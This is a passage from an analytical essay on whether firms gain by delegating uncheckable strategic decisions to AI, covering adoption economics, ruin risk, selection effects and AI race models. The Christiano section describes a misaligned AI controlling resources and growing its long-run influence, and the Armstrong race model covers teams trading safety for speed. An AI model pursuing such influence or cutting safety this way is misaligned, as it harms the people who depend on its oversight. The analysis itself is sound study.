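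Rivals may also be slow to adopt technology they could easily get. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, and the furnace accounted for only 12 per cent of US steel capacity in 1968, but about 80 per cent by 1980. An early adopter of AI could likewise keep a lead for years just because its rivals hesitate.

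### Waiting for a better system

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them tenfold in a year. If open-weight models follow the same path four months behind the leaders, they can complete tasks about half as long as the leaders can, or about a seventh as long if they are ten months behind.

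The pace at which time horizons are growing seems more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although one plausible kind of error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

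Better models give a follower an advantage on decisions that the early adopter can't reverse. On other decisions, the early adopter can switch to the better models too. If the pump maker used this year's model to choose Brazil, it will already have spent money on a warehouse there when next year's model comes out. A rival that waited can use the new model to choose its country.

But waiting has a cost. Suppose choosing the right country is worth $10 million more than choosing the wrong one, and a year's delay costs $1 million. Waiting a year for a new model then pays only if that model is more than ten percentage points more likely to choose correctly than the current one, for example 75 per cent instead of 60. An even better model will follow the year after, so a firm that always waits for the next one will never act. In research that Hoppe describes, Weiss found that uncertainty about future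 progress did discourage makers of printed circuit boards from adopting the technology already on sale.

Strategic judgment probably doesn't improve as fast as METR's time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

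Progress inside AI companies may be slower too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The two measures need not match, because companies' own tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but strategy is messy as well.

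If AI models' strategic judgment improves slowly, a follower has less reason to wait for a better model. But the early adopter then has less reason to delegate strategic decisions, since its current model is probably much better at code than at strategy.

### Watching the early adopters

A follower can also learn from other firms' experience without paying for it. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery describe how know-how spreads through staff who change jobs, technical conversations, publications and plant tours. They cite studies by Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent, and that 60 per cent of the innovations were duplicated within four years.

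Delegation is harder to copy intelligently than a patented product. A rival can see the pump maker's new warehouse in Brazil and open one nearby, and a few months later it will share the pump maker's luck, good or bad. But to learn whether to delegate its own decisions, the rival needs to know which decisions the AI made and whether they were right. A manager hired from the pump maker could tell it which ones the AI made, but often nobody knows whether they were right.

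A follower could learn more by watching many adopters at once. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting a ten-point gap between the AI and managers takes about 385 decisions from each, or 38 years for a single firm. Forty adopters and forty cautious firms, each making ten decisions a year, would produce that many in one year. If outsiders could see only profits and losses, they would need about 2,450 decisions from each group, or about six years of watching.

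This is much faster than any firm could learn alone, but the comparison could easily mislead. The adopters may have been better run before they delegated. If all forty used the same model and entered Brazil during the same boom, their results would contain much less information than the results of 400 independent decisions. Somebody, perhaps the company selling the AI, would have to collect the results, and firms would have to report their failures. Early adopters could also read the findings, so a public record would help them as much as it helped followers.

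### When it pays to let a rival go first

If adopting a technology reveals to everyone whether it works, each firm may want another to take the risk. Hoppe's survey describes a model by Mariotti in which firms wait for each other, and there is some chance that no firm ever adopts the technology.

*Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, 2000) combined this reason to wait with the race to be first. Two firms consider a technology that raises profits with probability *p* and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Both firms know *p*. When one of them adopts the technology, both find out whether it works. The second firm then adopts it only if it works, so the first adopter alone risks paying for a failure. Hoppe-Wewetzer's 2002 survey, published under the name Hoppe, describes the model.

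If *p* is above a certain threshold, the firms race to be first, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, and going first ends up worth no more than going second. If *p* is below the threshold, the firms don't race. One adopts at the date that suits it best, and the other does better by learning from the result.

The size of the effect is clear from the earlier example of two firms racing to adopt a technology whose cost falls from $100 million. Adding a chance of failure gives these results:

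| Chance that the technology works | First adoption | Value of first adopter | Value of second adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | After 2.2 years | $88 million | $88 million |
| 90% | After 3.7 years | $91 million | $91 million |
| 60% | After 28 years | $100.4 million | $100.5 million |

With a 60 per cent chance of success, the firms wait until adopting costs only about $6 million. The first adopter risks so little by then that the second adopter's advantage is tiny. But both firms are worth more than they would be if the technology were certain to work, because neither wastes money on a race. Hoppe notes that a slightly lower chance of success can therefore make both firms' values jump.

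Two of the model's assumptions fail for uncheckable decisions. Nobody knows how likely the AI's judgment is to be good, and one firm's experience doesn't settle for the other whether it is.

### When nobody can see the results

A simpler example shows how much depends on seeing the results. Suppose a firm that delegates its strategy to AI gains $10 million a year if the AI's judgment is good and loses $12 million a year if it is bad. The example covers two years, and neither firm's choice affects the other's profits. The early adopter delegates at once, while the follower waits a year before deciding.

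If the AI's judgment is equally likely to be good or bad, the early adopter expects to lose $1 million in the first year (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12). If the adopter can then see which it is, it will continue only if the judgment is good. That adds an expected $5 million (0.5 × 10), for a total of $4 million. A follower that sees the same result avoids the first year's expected loss, so it expects to gain the full $5 million.

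If the first year reveals nothing, the follower still faces even odds. It would expect to lose money by delegating, so it should keep its managers in charge, and its expected gain from watching falls from $5 million to zero.

Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI's judgment is good. Delegating earns an expected $1.2 million a year (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12). If firms can't tell from the results whether the AI's judgment is good, a firm that delegates at once expects $2.4 million over the two years, and one that waits a year expects $1.2 million.

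| Chance that judgment is good | Who can see the first year's result | Delegate at once | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both firms | $4 million | $5 million |
| 50% | Nobody | −$1 million | $0 |
| 50% | Only the early adopter | $4 million | $0 |
| 60% | Both firms | $7.2 million | $6 million |
| 60% | Nobody | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| 60% | Only the early adopter | $7.2 million | $1.2 million |

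(When nobody can see the result and the odds are even, the table assumes that the early adopter stops after a year. If it continued, it would expect to lose $2 million.)

Uncheckability therefore weakens the follower's usual advantage of learning from someone else's mistake. It also stops the early adopter from learning when to quit. At 60 per cent odds, hiding the result costs each firm $4.8 million. The early adopter's lead stays at $1.2 million because that is what it expects to earn in the first year. Acting first is better at these odds whether or not anyone can see the result.

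A cautious firm therefore can't assume that it will learn the answer by waiting. But this is a reason to delegate early only if the AI's chance of having good judgment is above about 55 per cent (12 ÷ 22), the point at which a year of delegation breaks even. A firm that believes the chance is 60 per cent should delegate early and one that believes it is 50 per cent should not, and neither will ever see a result that corrects its estimate. Even at 60 per cent, the early adopter has a 40 per cent chance of losing $24 million over the two years.

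The early adopter has its largest lead over its rival when only it can see the results. At 60 per cent odds, that lead is $6 million. An AI developer that runs experiments in private may be in roughly this position. But the developer can check the decisions involved, so this case supports early delegation only where the adopter gets feedback its rivals don't.

Better models can let a follower overtake an early adopter. Suppose nobody sees the results, but next year's model has an 80 per cent chance of having good judgment instead of 60. A follower that starts with the new model expects to earn $5.6 million in the second year. An early adopter that upgrades expects $6.8 million in total and stays ahead. If the early adopter is tied to the old model's decisions, it expects only $2.4 million and the follower overtakes it. The new model would need only about a 66 per cent chance of good judgment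 for the follower to overtake an early adopter tied to the old decisions.

### Copying a strategy

A follower can copy a strategy without understanding why it works. To explore how far such copying could go, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an imagined world in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In it, an AI with unintended goals controls 1 per cent of all resources and people control the other 99 per cent. If people formed 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, no group should do worse than the AI, because they would all start from the same position, and so people would keep 99 per cent of the influence.

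This argument depends on what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. In business, this means that if one pump maker gets ahead by delegating, an equally well-placed competitor could have done the same.

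If the assumption holds, early adopters have no edge from the strategy itself, but they may still have one from timing. A follower can copy the decision to delegate, but it will be too late to sign the distributors who signed with the early adopter two years before.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers AI alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't make it pursue their goals, building it helps only those whose goals happen to match the AI's. The strategy would also fail for the pump maker and every competitor that bought the same system.

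Rivals may also fail to catch up because they care about different things. Christiano supposes that an AI spends everything on future influence, while people spend a tenth of their resources on it and enjoy the rest. The AI's share of influence could then grow from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. A pump maker whose owners want dividends will likewise grow more slowly than one whose owners reinvest every dollar. Reckless actors can also take productive risks that careful ones avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much for human extinction, since he thinks extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident.

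He concludes that the assumption isn't quite true but is close enough to act on. He also thinks a large majority would not have to rely on copying, because it could stop a minority from doing something harmful. Cautious firms could likewise ask a regulator to restrict a dangerous use of AI instead of adopting it.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. This objection is especially relevant to uncheckable decisions. If an AI runs the pump maker by a plan that no manager can follow, a rival run by managers can copy the warehouse but not the reasoning behind the AI's future decisions. The rival would have to delegate too in order to keep up, but once it did, the early adopter would lose its special advantage.

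The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the same assumption in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He separated two problems that people often confuse. One is an arms race, where both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons and save the money, so an agreement could help them both. The other arises when an actor's own values put it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible, and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy them without giving up that use, and the locusts would have no interest in an agreement to slow down.

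Carlsmith also gives more ordinary examples. An actor that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that is willing to, and an actor that has to protect people has a weakness that others lack. Agents that are less reflective or cautious may also have a competitive advantage, "even if they're making mistakes by their own lights". This nearly describes a firm that delegates without checking. It saves the time its rivals spend deliberating, and it might outgrow them even though its owners would regret the choice if they thought it through.

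Carlsmith presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how common they are. He is writing about the very long run, where small advantages have time to accumulate. The advantages he describes also go to careless or unscrupulous actors no matter when they start. A pump maker that delegates early but won't let its AI mislead distributors concedes this advantage to a ruthless latecomer. If such advantages keep rivals behind, it will be because the rivals refuse to copy the leader, not because they started late.

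### The record of market pioneers

Many early studies found that pioneers, the firms that open new markets, have a large advantage over those that follow. In PIMS, a widely used database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent, and 70 per cent of market leaders were pioneers.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) questioned these figures because PIMS covered only surviving businesses and let them classify themselves. Of those businesses, 52 per cent called themselves pioneers. A company that dominates a market may believe it was first, especially if the real pioneer went bankrupt long ago. They instead used published historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted only the first firm to sell in a category as its pioneer. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and their average market share was much lower than earlier studies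 had reported. Early market leaders did much better in the long run, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

Followers fail too, so a high failure rate among pioneers doesn't show that going first is a mistake. The early leaders are a poor comparison because Golder and Tellis selected them for having already succeeded. In 2002, Robinson and Min made a fairer comparison, between 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in industrial goods markets. After ten years, 66 per cent of the pioneers had survived, compared with 48 per cent of the early followers, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

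The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. About a third of Robinson and Min's pioneers failed within ten years, and more would presumably have failed later. Golder and Tellis found a failure rate of almost half, but they followed some categories for much longer, so the yearly risk of failure could have been similar in both studies.

Pioneers' odds of survival relative to followers also depend on the kind of market. Min's doctoral dissertation at Purdue, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, separated really new products from incremental improvements. Among incremental products, 184 pioneers survived at significantly higher rates than 298 early followers. Among really new products, 55 pioneers survived at no higher rates than 101 early followers, though with so few pioneers the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

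Survival and market share are also different from profit. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that being first helped businesses win customers but raised their average costs by even more. Pioneers were more profitable for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, so whether a study finds an advantage can depend on how many years it covers.

In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) tested how much a study's methods affect whether it finds an advantage for first movers. Studies were much more likely to find one if they measured market share rather than profit or survival, selected individual industries, or did not account for how strong the competing firms were. The data suggested that tests with none of these questionable features would find an advantage no more often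 than expected by chance.

VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affects the results, although this was one of Golder and Tellis's main complaints. The low market shares that Golder and Tellis found may therefore result more from their stricter definition of a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute that definition because it makes Xerox a latecomer to copiers, whereas they would count it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

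For anyone seeking advice in these studies, the most serious problem is probably that they leave out how strong the firms were. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that a firm may succeed because of the same skills that let it go first. If well-run firms pioneer more often, pioneers will do better on average even if going first adds nothing. A badly run firm that copied their timing would then gain little. Studies of AI will have the same problem if the first firms to delegate decisions to it are unusually good at using data.

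### Entering a market and changing who decides

A pump maker that enters Brazil first gains customers whom its rivals then have to win away. But it takes nothing from its rivals on the day it hands a decision from a manager to an AI, and its customers may never learn of the change.

Lieberman and Montgomery think a first mover's advantage needs a specific source, such as technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take before others, customers who find it hard to switch, or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. Delegation provides none of these directly if the firm buys its AI from a supplier that also sells to competitors. It can lead to them only through the AI's decisions, such as an early one that might secure the best distributors. The pioneer studies cover firms that had already found something to sell, so they can't show whether an AI would find something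 to sell.

In some ways, the comparison with pioneers makes delegation look worse than it is. A pioneer often has to spend money teaching customers what the product is for, and followers benefit from that spending. A firm that delegates doesn't have this expense. It can also return the next decision to its managers more easily than a manufacturer can abandon a factory, as long as somebody still knows how to make the decision. Lieberman and Montgomery also note that methods a firm uses internally tend to leak out more slowly than products do.

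Followers in new markets usually have better information than followers of AI adopters, because they can see that customers are buying a product and can often take it apart. Delegating strategy to AI is closer to a really new product than to an incremental one, since firms have little experience with it. Pioneers of really new products showed no survival advantage in Min's dissertation.

Studies of new production technology are a closer comparison, because such technology also changes how a firm works without giving it a new market. Karshenas and Stoneman, whose research Hoppe describes, examined when British firms adopted computer-controlled machine tools. They found that a firm's size and expectations affected the timing, but found little evidence that the number of earlier adopters or the firm's place in the order of adoption did. This suggests that firms were not racing for an advantage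 available only to the first adopter. The comparison is limited, however, because a factory manager can measure a machine tool's output on the day it arrives, which is not possible with uncheckable strategic decisions.

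## Errors large enough to remove the early adopter

A cautious firm may outlast an early adopter even if it never catches up. Most bad decisions cost money that a firm can earn back. The property company Zillow lost heavily on homes it had relied on software to price, but it closed that business and stayed in operation. But a ruined firm cannot recover, so it loses its future growth as well as what it has already built.

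### A bet that loses on average

The two pump makers in the earlier example each have sales of $100 million a year, and the adopter grows by 30 per cent a year while the cautious firm grows by 20. Suppose the adopter also has a 10 per cent chance each year of making a decision so bad that it goes bankrupt and shuts down.

The adopter's accounts will show 30 per cent growth in every year that it survives. An average over all the adopters still in business will show the same. But the average over all the adopters that started the year, including those that failed, is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. That is growth of 17 per cent, less than the cautious firm's 20. Delegating breaks even when the yearly chance of ruin, *q*, satisfies

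(1 − *q*) × 1.3 = 1.2,

which gives a *q* of about 7.7 per cent.

An adopter with a 10 per cent yearly risk of failing has a 35 per cent chance of still being in business after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If it survives, it sells $1,379 million a year, about 2.2 times the cautious firm's $619 million. Counting the cases where it has failed, its expected sales are only 0.78 times the cautious firm's, so delegating was the worse choice on average.

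Cautious firms could easily draw the opposite conclusion, that they should have delegated too. If ten pump makers delegate and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one survives the ten years is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 98.7 per cent. A cautious firm will therefore almost certainly face a competitor more than twice its size.

The result depends heavily on the yearly risk.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance that an adopter survives ten years | Expected size relative to a cautious firm | Chance that at least one of ten survives, if failures are independent |
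|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 1.82 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 1.33 | Over 99.9% |
| 7.7% | 45% | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.78 | 98.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.24 | 68% |

When the risk of an error that removes the adopter rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, delegation goes from an excellent bet to a poor one, but the chance of seeing a large surviving adopter hardly changes.

Delegation can raise a firm's expected size even if it puts most adopters out of business. If an adopter has a 5 per cent risk of failing each year, it has only about a one in five chance of still being in business after 30 years. But each survivor is 11 times as large as a cautious firm, so an adopter's expected size is 2.4 times a cautious firm's. An investor with shares in a hundred adopters might be happy with this result, but a founder whose wealth is all in one of them probably wouldn't be. A country's citizens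 are in a similar position to the founder, because they can't spread their risk over a hundred governments.

A firm can also make ruin less likely by limiting how much it can lose from any one decision. The pump maker could put part of its business in a separate company, let AI run only that part, and move money between the two each year to keep their shares constant. If the AI-run part has a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing everything, the firm's long-run growth is highest when that part makes up about 35 per cent of the business. Growth then averages 20.7 per cent a year after allowing for the occasional loss, barely better than the cautious firm's 20 per cent. Most of the apparent ten-point advantage therefore disappears once the firm limits its exposure enough to survive. The separation may not protect the firm if it has guaranteed the AI-run company's debts, because both can then fail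 together.

### When caution can also be fatal

The model's most doubtful assumption is that cautious firms never fail. Faster rivals may take their customers, in which case the comparison depends on how much risk delegation adds. If cautious firms face a 5 per cent yearly chance of ruin, the adopter's break-even risk rises from 7.7 to 12.3 per cent. An adopter with a 10 per cent yearly risk then has an expected size after ten years of about 1.3 times a cautious firm's.

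Hegseth believes moving too slowly is riskier for the US military than imperfect alignment. The best argument for this view is that a state that falls far enough behind could lose a war. But the argument needs estimates of both risks, and his memo gives neither. It also depends on whether an enemy's AI systems are making better decisions, since a state gains nothing by copying an enemy's mistakes.

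Nobody has measured the yearly chance that delegating strategy would ruin a real firm. The nearest evidence comes from CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, where more than half of the runs ended in bankruptcy within 500 days. But each run started with no customers, and an established pump maker could survive many mistakes that would bankrupt a start-up.

### Failing together

So far we have assumed that the adopters fail independently. If all ten use the same AI model, they could make the same mistake in the same year. For example, the model might advise each of them to borrow in dollars to expand in Brazil. If the Brazilian currency then collapsed, all ten would have debts they couldn't pay.

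If the ten adopters always fail together, the chance that any of them survives ten years falls from 98.6 per cent to 35 per cent. Each adopter's odds are unchanged, and on average 3.5 still survive, but either all ten survive or none do. A cautious firm therefore has a 65 per cent chance of facing no surviving adopter, in which case it may be able to take over their customers.

Real adopters would probably be somewhere in between, because they would use the same model with different data and different managers. If about half of the 10 per cent yearly risk comes from mistakes they all share, the chance that at least one survives is about 60 per cent. Adding more adopters hardly raises that chance, because a shared mistake would remove all of them, however many there were.

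Correlated failure can also hurt cautious firms. They may depend on the same banks and distributors as the adopters, and those could fail if half the industry collapsed. A government is more likely to rescue ten large employers than one. If adopters expect a rescue when they fail together, each has a reason to use the same model as the others, even if a different one would be slightly better.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

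A follower may do better than either the early adopter or a firm that never delegates. Suppose delegating carries a 10 per cent yearly risk of ruin for the first three years, which then falls to 2 per cent as AI improves. The early adopter delegates from the start, while the follower keeps its managers in charge for those three years and then delegates.

| | Chance of surviving ten years | Sales if it survives | Average sales, counting failures as zero |
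|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegates | 100% | $619 million | $619 million |
| Delegates at once | 63% | $1,379 million | $872 million |
| Delegates after three years | 87% | $1,084 million | $941 million |

The early adopter stays 27 per cent larger than the follower if both survive, but the follower does better on average once the risk of failure is included. If the early adopter's risk of failure in the first three years is only 5 per cent, its average rises to about $1,026 million and exceeds the follower's. Going first gives the higher average only if the risk in those years is below the same 7.7 per cent.

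Bankruptcies are public, so a follower can observe them more easily than it can judge whether an AI's choices are good. But it may need many years of data to conclude from an absence of bankruptcies that the risk is low. If the true yearly risk of bankruptcy were 7.7 per cent, 38 years without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A single firm would need 38 years to build such a record, while ten independent adopters could together build it in just under four.

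If the ten firms all use the same model, four years without a failure provide only four years of evidence. With a shared risk of 10 per cent a year, the industry has a 66 per cent chance of getting through four years unharmed. A follower that treated those years as 40 independent results would conclude that delegation was safe and adopt a system as dangerous as everyone else's.

### Long-Term Capital Management

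The American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had a record of almost that length. It began trading in 1994 and mostly bet that small differences between the prices of similar bonds would shrink. After fees, it earned its investors about 20 per cent in its first ten months, 43 per cent in 1995, 41 per cent in 1996 and 17 per cent in 1997. A dollar invested at the start had grown to about $2.83 by the end of 1997.

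The fund borrowed heavily to make large profits from such small differences. In early 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of its own money, so a fall of about 4 per cent in their value would have wiped it out. In August, Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold bonds, and the differences that the fund expected to shrink grew instead. By late September it had lost more than 90 per cent of its capital for the year, and a dollar invested when the fund opened was worth about 24 cents.

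The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then helped arrange a rescue in which fourteen banks and brokerages put in about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. Without this money, the fund would probably have collapsed within days. The fund paid back its rescuers and closed by early 2000.

The fund's four good years had not revealed the risk, and they had attracted imitators. When banks with similar bets sold them during the crisis, the sales pushed prices further against the fund. This was a correlated failure, even though the firms shared no software. Some outside investors did well because the fund had returned $2.7 billion to them at the end of 1997, so that money was no longer in the fund when it failed.

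People using statistical models ran Long-Term Capital Management, and two of its partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The case shows that highly skilled decision-makers can miss such risks for years, even in a business where they see prices every day. Because people made the decisions, it doesn't show that AI is more likely than people to take these risks.

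### Whether competition selects good judgment

Competition can solve this problem over time, as firms with bad AI systems fail and firms with good ones remain. Suppose half of the adopters have a careful system with a 5 per cent yearly risk of ruin and half have a reckless one with a 15 per cent risk. After ten years, 60 per cent of the careful adopters and 20 per cent of the reckless ones have survived. Three quarters of the survivors then have a careful system, but 60 per cent of all the adopters have failed.

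But the largest firm may still be one with a reckless system. If reckless systems produce 40 per cent growth and careful ones produce 30, a reckless survivor is about twice the size of a careful one. If there are five adopters of each kind and their failures are independent, the chance that the largest has a reckless system is about two thirds.

Longer competition can also make survival a worse sign of skill. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell and colleagues simulate 50 firms, half of them skilled. A firm's performance is its luck, which it draws once and keeps for life, plus one point if it is skilled. In every period, new firms, half of them skilled, replace the worst-performing tenth.

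As weak firms leave, the performance that a firm needs to survive keeps rising. Whether this favours skill depends on how common extreme luck is. If luck follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large strokes of luck are so rare that nearly all of the top performers are skilled. If luck has a *long tail*, extreme luck is common enough that one point of skill makes almost no difference at the top. Applying their model to a group that starts out half skilled gives these shares:

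| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share of survivors, bell-curve luck | Skilled share of survivors, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 63% | 60% |
| Above 1 | 76% | 67% |
| Above 3 | 94% | 59% |
| Above 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

When luck is long-tailed, the share of skilled firms in the whole industry rises at first and then falls back towards a half. In the simulation, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have survived 20. By then, many skilled firms with only moderate luck have been pushed out, and the unskilled firms that remain are the extraordinarily lucky ones.

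The same thing happens if no firm leaves but firms with above-average performance grow by 10 per cent each period and the others shrink by 10 per cent. Skilled firms gain market share at first, and then the luckiest firm takes over almost the whole market. If newcomers try to imitate the survivors, the skilled share still eventually falls unless they imitate perfectly.

The skilled share declines only if luck has a long tail and persists, skill has a limited effect on results, and firms have to beat each other rather than pass a fixed standard. If firms draw new luck in every period, the skilled share keeps rising even with long-tailed luck, because an unskilled firm has to be lucky again and again. The careful and reckless adopters face a fresh risk each year, so survival is some evidence of good judgment. It is much weaker evidence for a pump maker whose early orders brought in more orders.

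Denrell and colleagues note that the survivors' average performance keeps rising in their model, so an investor who cares only about performance may not mind that the survivors are no longer especially skilled. This matters more to a firm choosing which survivor's AI system to copy, because the firm can buy the system but can't reproduce the survivor's lucky start.

Competition can even favour bad judgment. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models pairs of competitors who may each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that competitor gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each competitor is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength, by the same amount. An overconfident competitor also overestimates its own strength. More successful ways of judging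 strength become more common, because the competitors who use them survive or because others copy them.

If *r* ÷ *c* is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly the size of the error in judging rivals. With that much overconfidence, nobody walks away from a contest they would have won. Competitors also enter some fights they lose, but the resource is valuable enough to make up for those losses.

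If *r* ÷ *c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident competitors can coexist, and a population of accurate judges can also be stable if errors are small enough. Below 1/3, everyone can end up underconfident. If errors follow a bell curve, which may be more realistic, overconfidence wins whenever *r* ÷ *c* is above about 0.7. That threshold falls to about 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as it harms the loser.

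Suppose a market in Brazil is worth $20 million to the pump maker that wins it, and a price war would cost each firm $10 million. The ratio of prize to cost is 2, so overconfidence is an advantage. A firm that overrated its AI's plan would sometimes win the market because a stronger competitor was too cautious to enter. The firm could grow faster than its rivals even if the AI's judgment were no better than that of the managers it replaced.

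The ratio is very different if a price war could bankrupt the firm. If losing would cost $100 million, and the winner's cost is the same, the ratio is 0.2 and underconfidence does better. Johnson and Fowler's result therefore applies best to contests whose losers survive. Overconfidence that helps a firm in many small contests can still destroy it in a large one. Johnson and Fowler also note that a bias can persist after the costs of conflict have risen.

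They also find that the best amount of bias grows as competitors become less certain about each other's strength. They expect overconfidence to be especially common with new or complex technologies and in international relations, if the prize is large enough. Delegating uncheckable decisions fits this description well. But the model is about how competitors judge their own strength, and trusting an AI system too much is only similar to that. The result is also theoretical, and firms may be overconfident about AI for other reasons, such as good marketing.

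### Races that can leave no winner

In the ruin model, an adopter's cautious rivals remain when it fails, but some failures could harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, the other teams suffer too, so being cautious doesn't protect them.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success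 as bad as a disaster.

The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, so a team gains little by cutting safety. If *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot that way.

When none of the *n* teams knows even its own capability, the calculation is short. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *xse* ÷ *μ*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *x*. The cost is therefore *x* ÷ *n*. The two balance when

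*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, the result is *s* = 1/2. Each team accepts an even chance of disaster, although both would be better off if they agreed to be perfectly safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

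| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them always makes it safer. The race is also safer when success depends more on capability than on taking risks (a higher *μ*). Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing about their chances have less reason to. However, if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large enough, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely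 to win against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between the teams, sharing technology, merging projects and favouring lines of research where risk-taking brings little advantage. They also mention agreements to keep everyone safer than they would be in a race.

The model is about building AI, but an AI developer that stops checking its systems' strategic decisions to move faster makes a similar trade. In one respect the model understates the risk for such a developer, because it assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, and a team that hands over decisions it can't check doesn't know this. If the team is also overconfident, the real chance of disaster will be higher than it chose to accept. On the other hand, the teams in the model choose only once, while real developers could slow down after a frightening accident that falls short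 of a disaster, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China took a small step towards an agreement of this kind in November 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

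China's written account of the meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's position rather than an agreement between the two leaders, and it doesn't mention military decisions. According to the headline of Udinmwen's report, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

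China and the United States had put more in writing after an earlier visit. The September list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These agreements don't limit what either country may delegate to AI, but a working channel could keep an AI system's error from starting a war, which would make ruin less likely even if the race continued.

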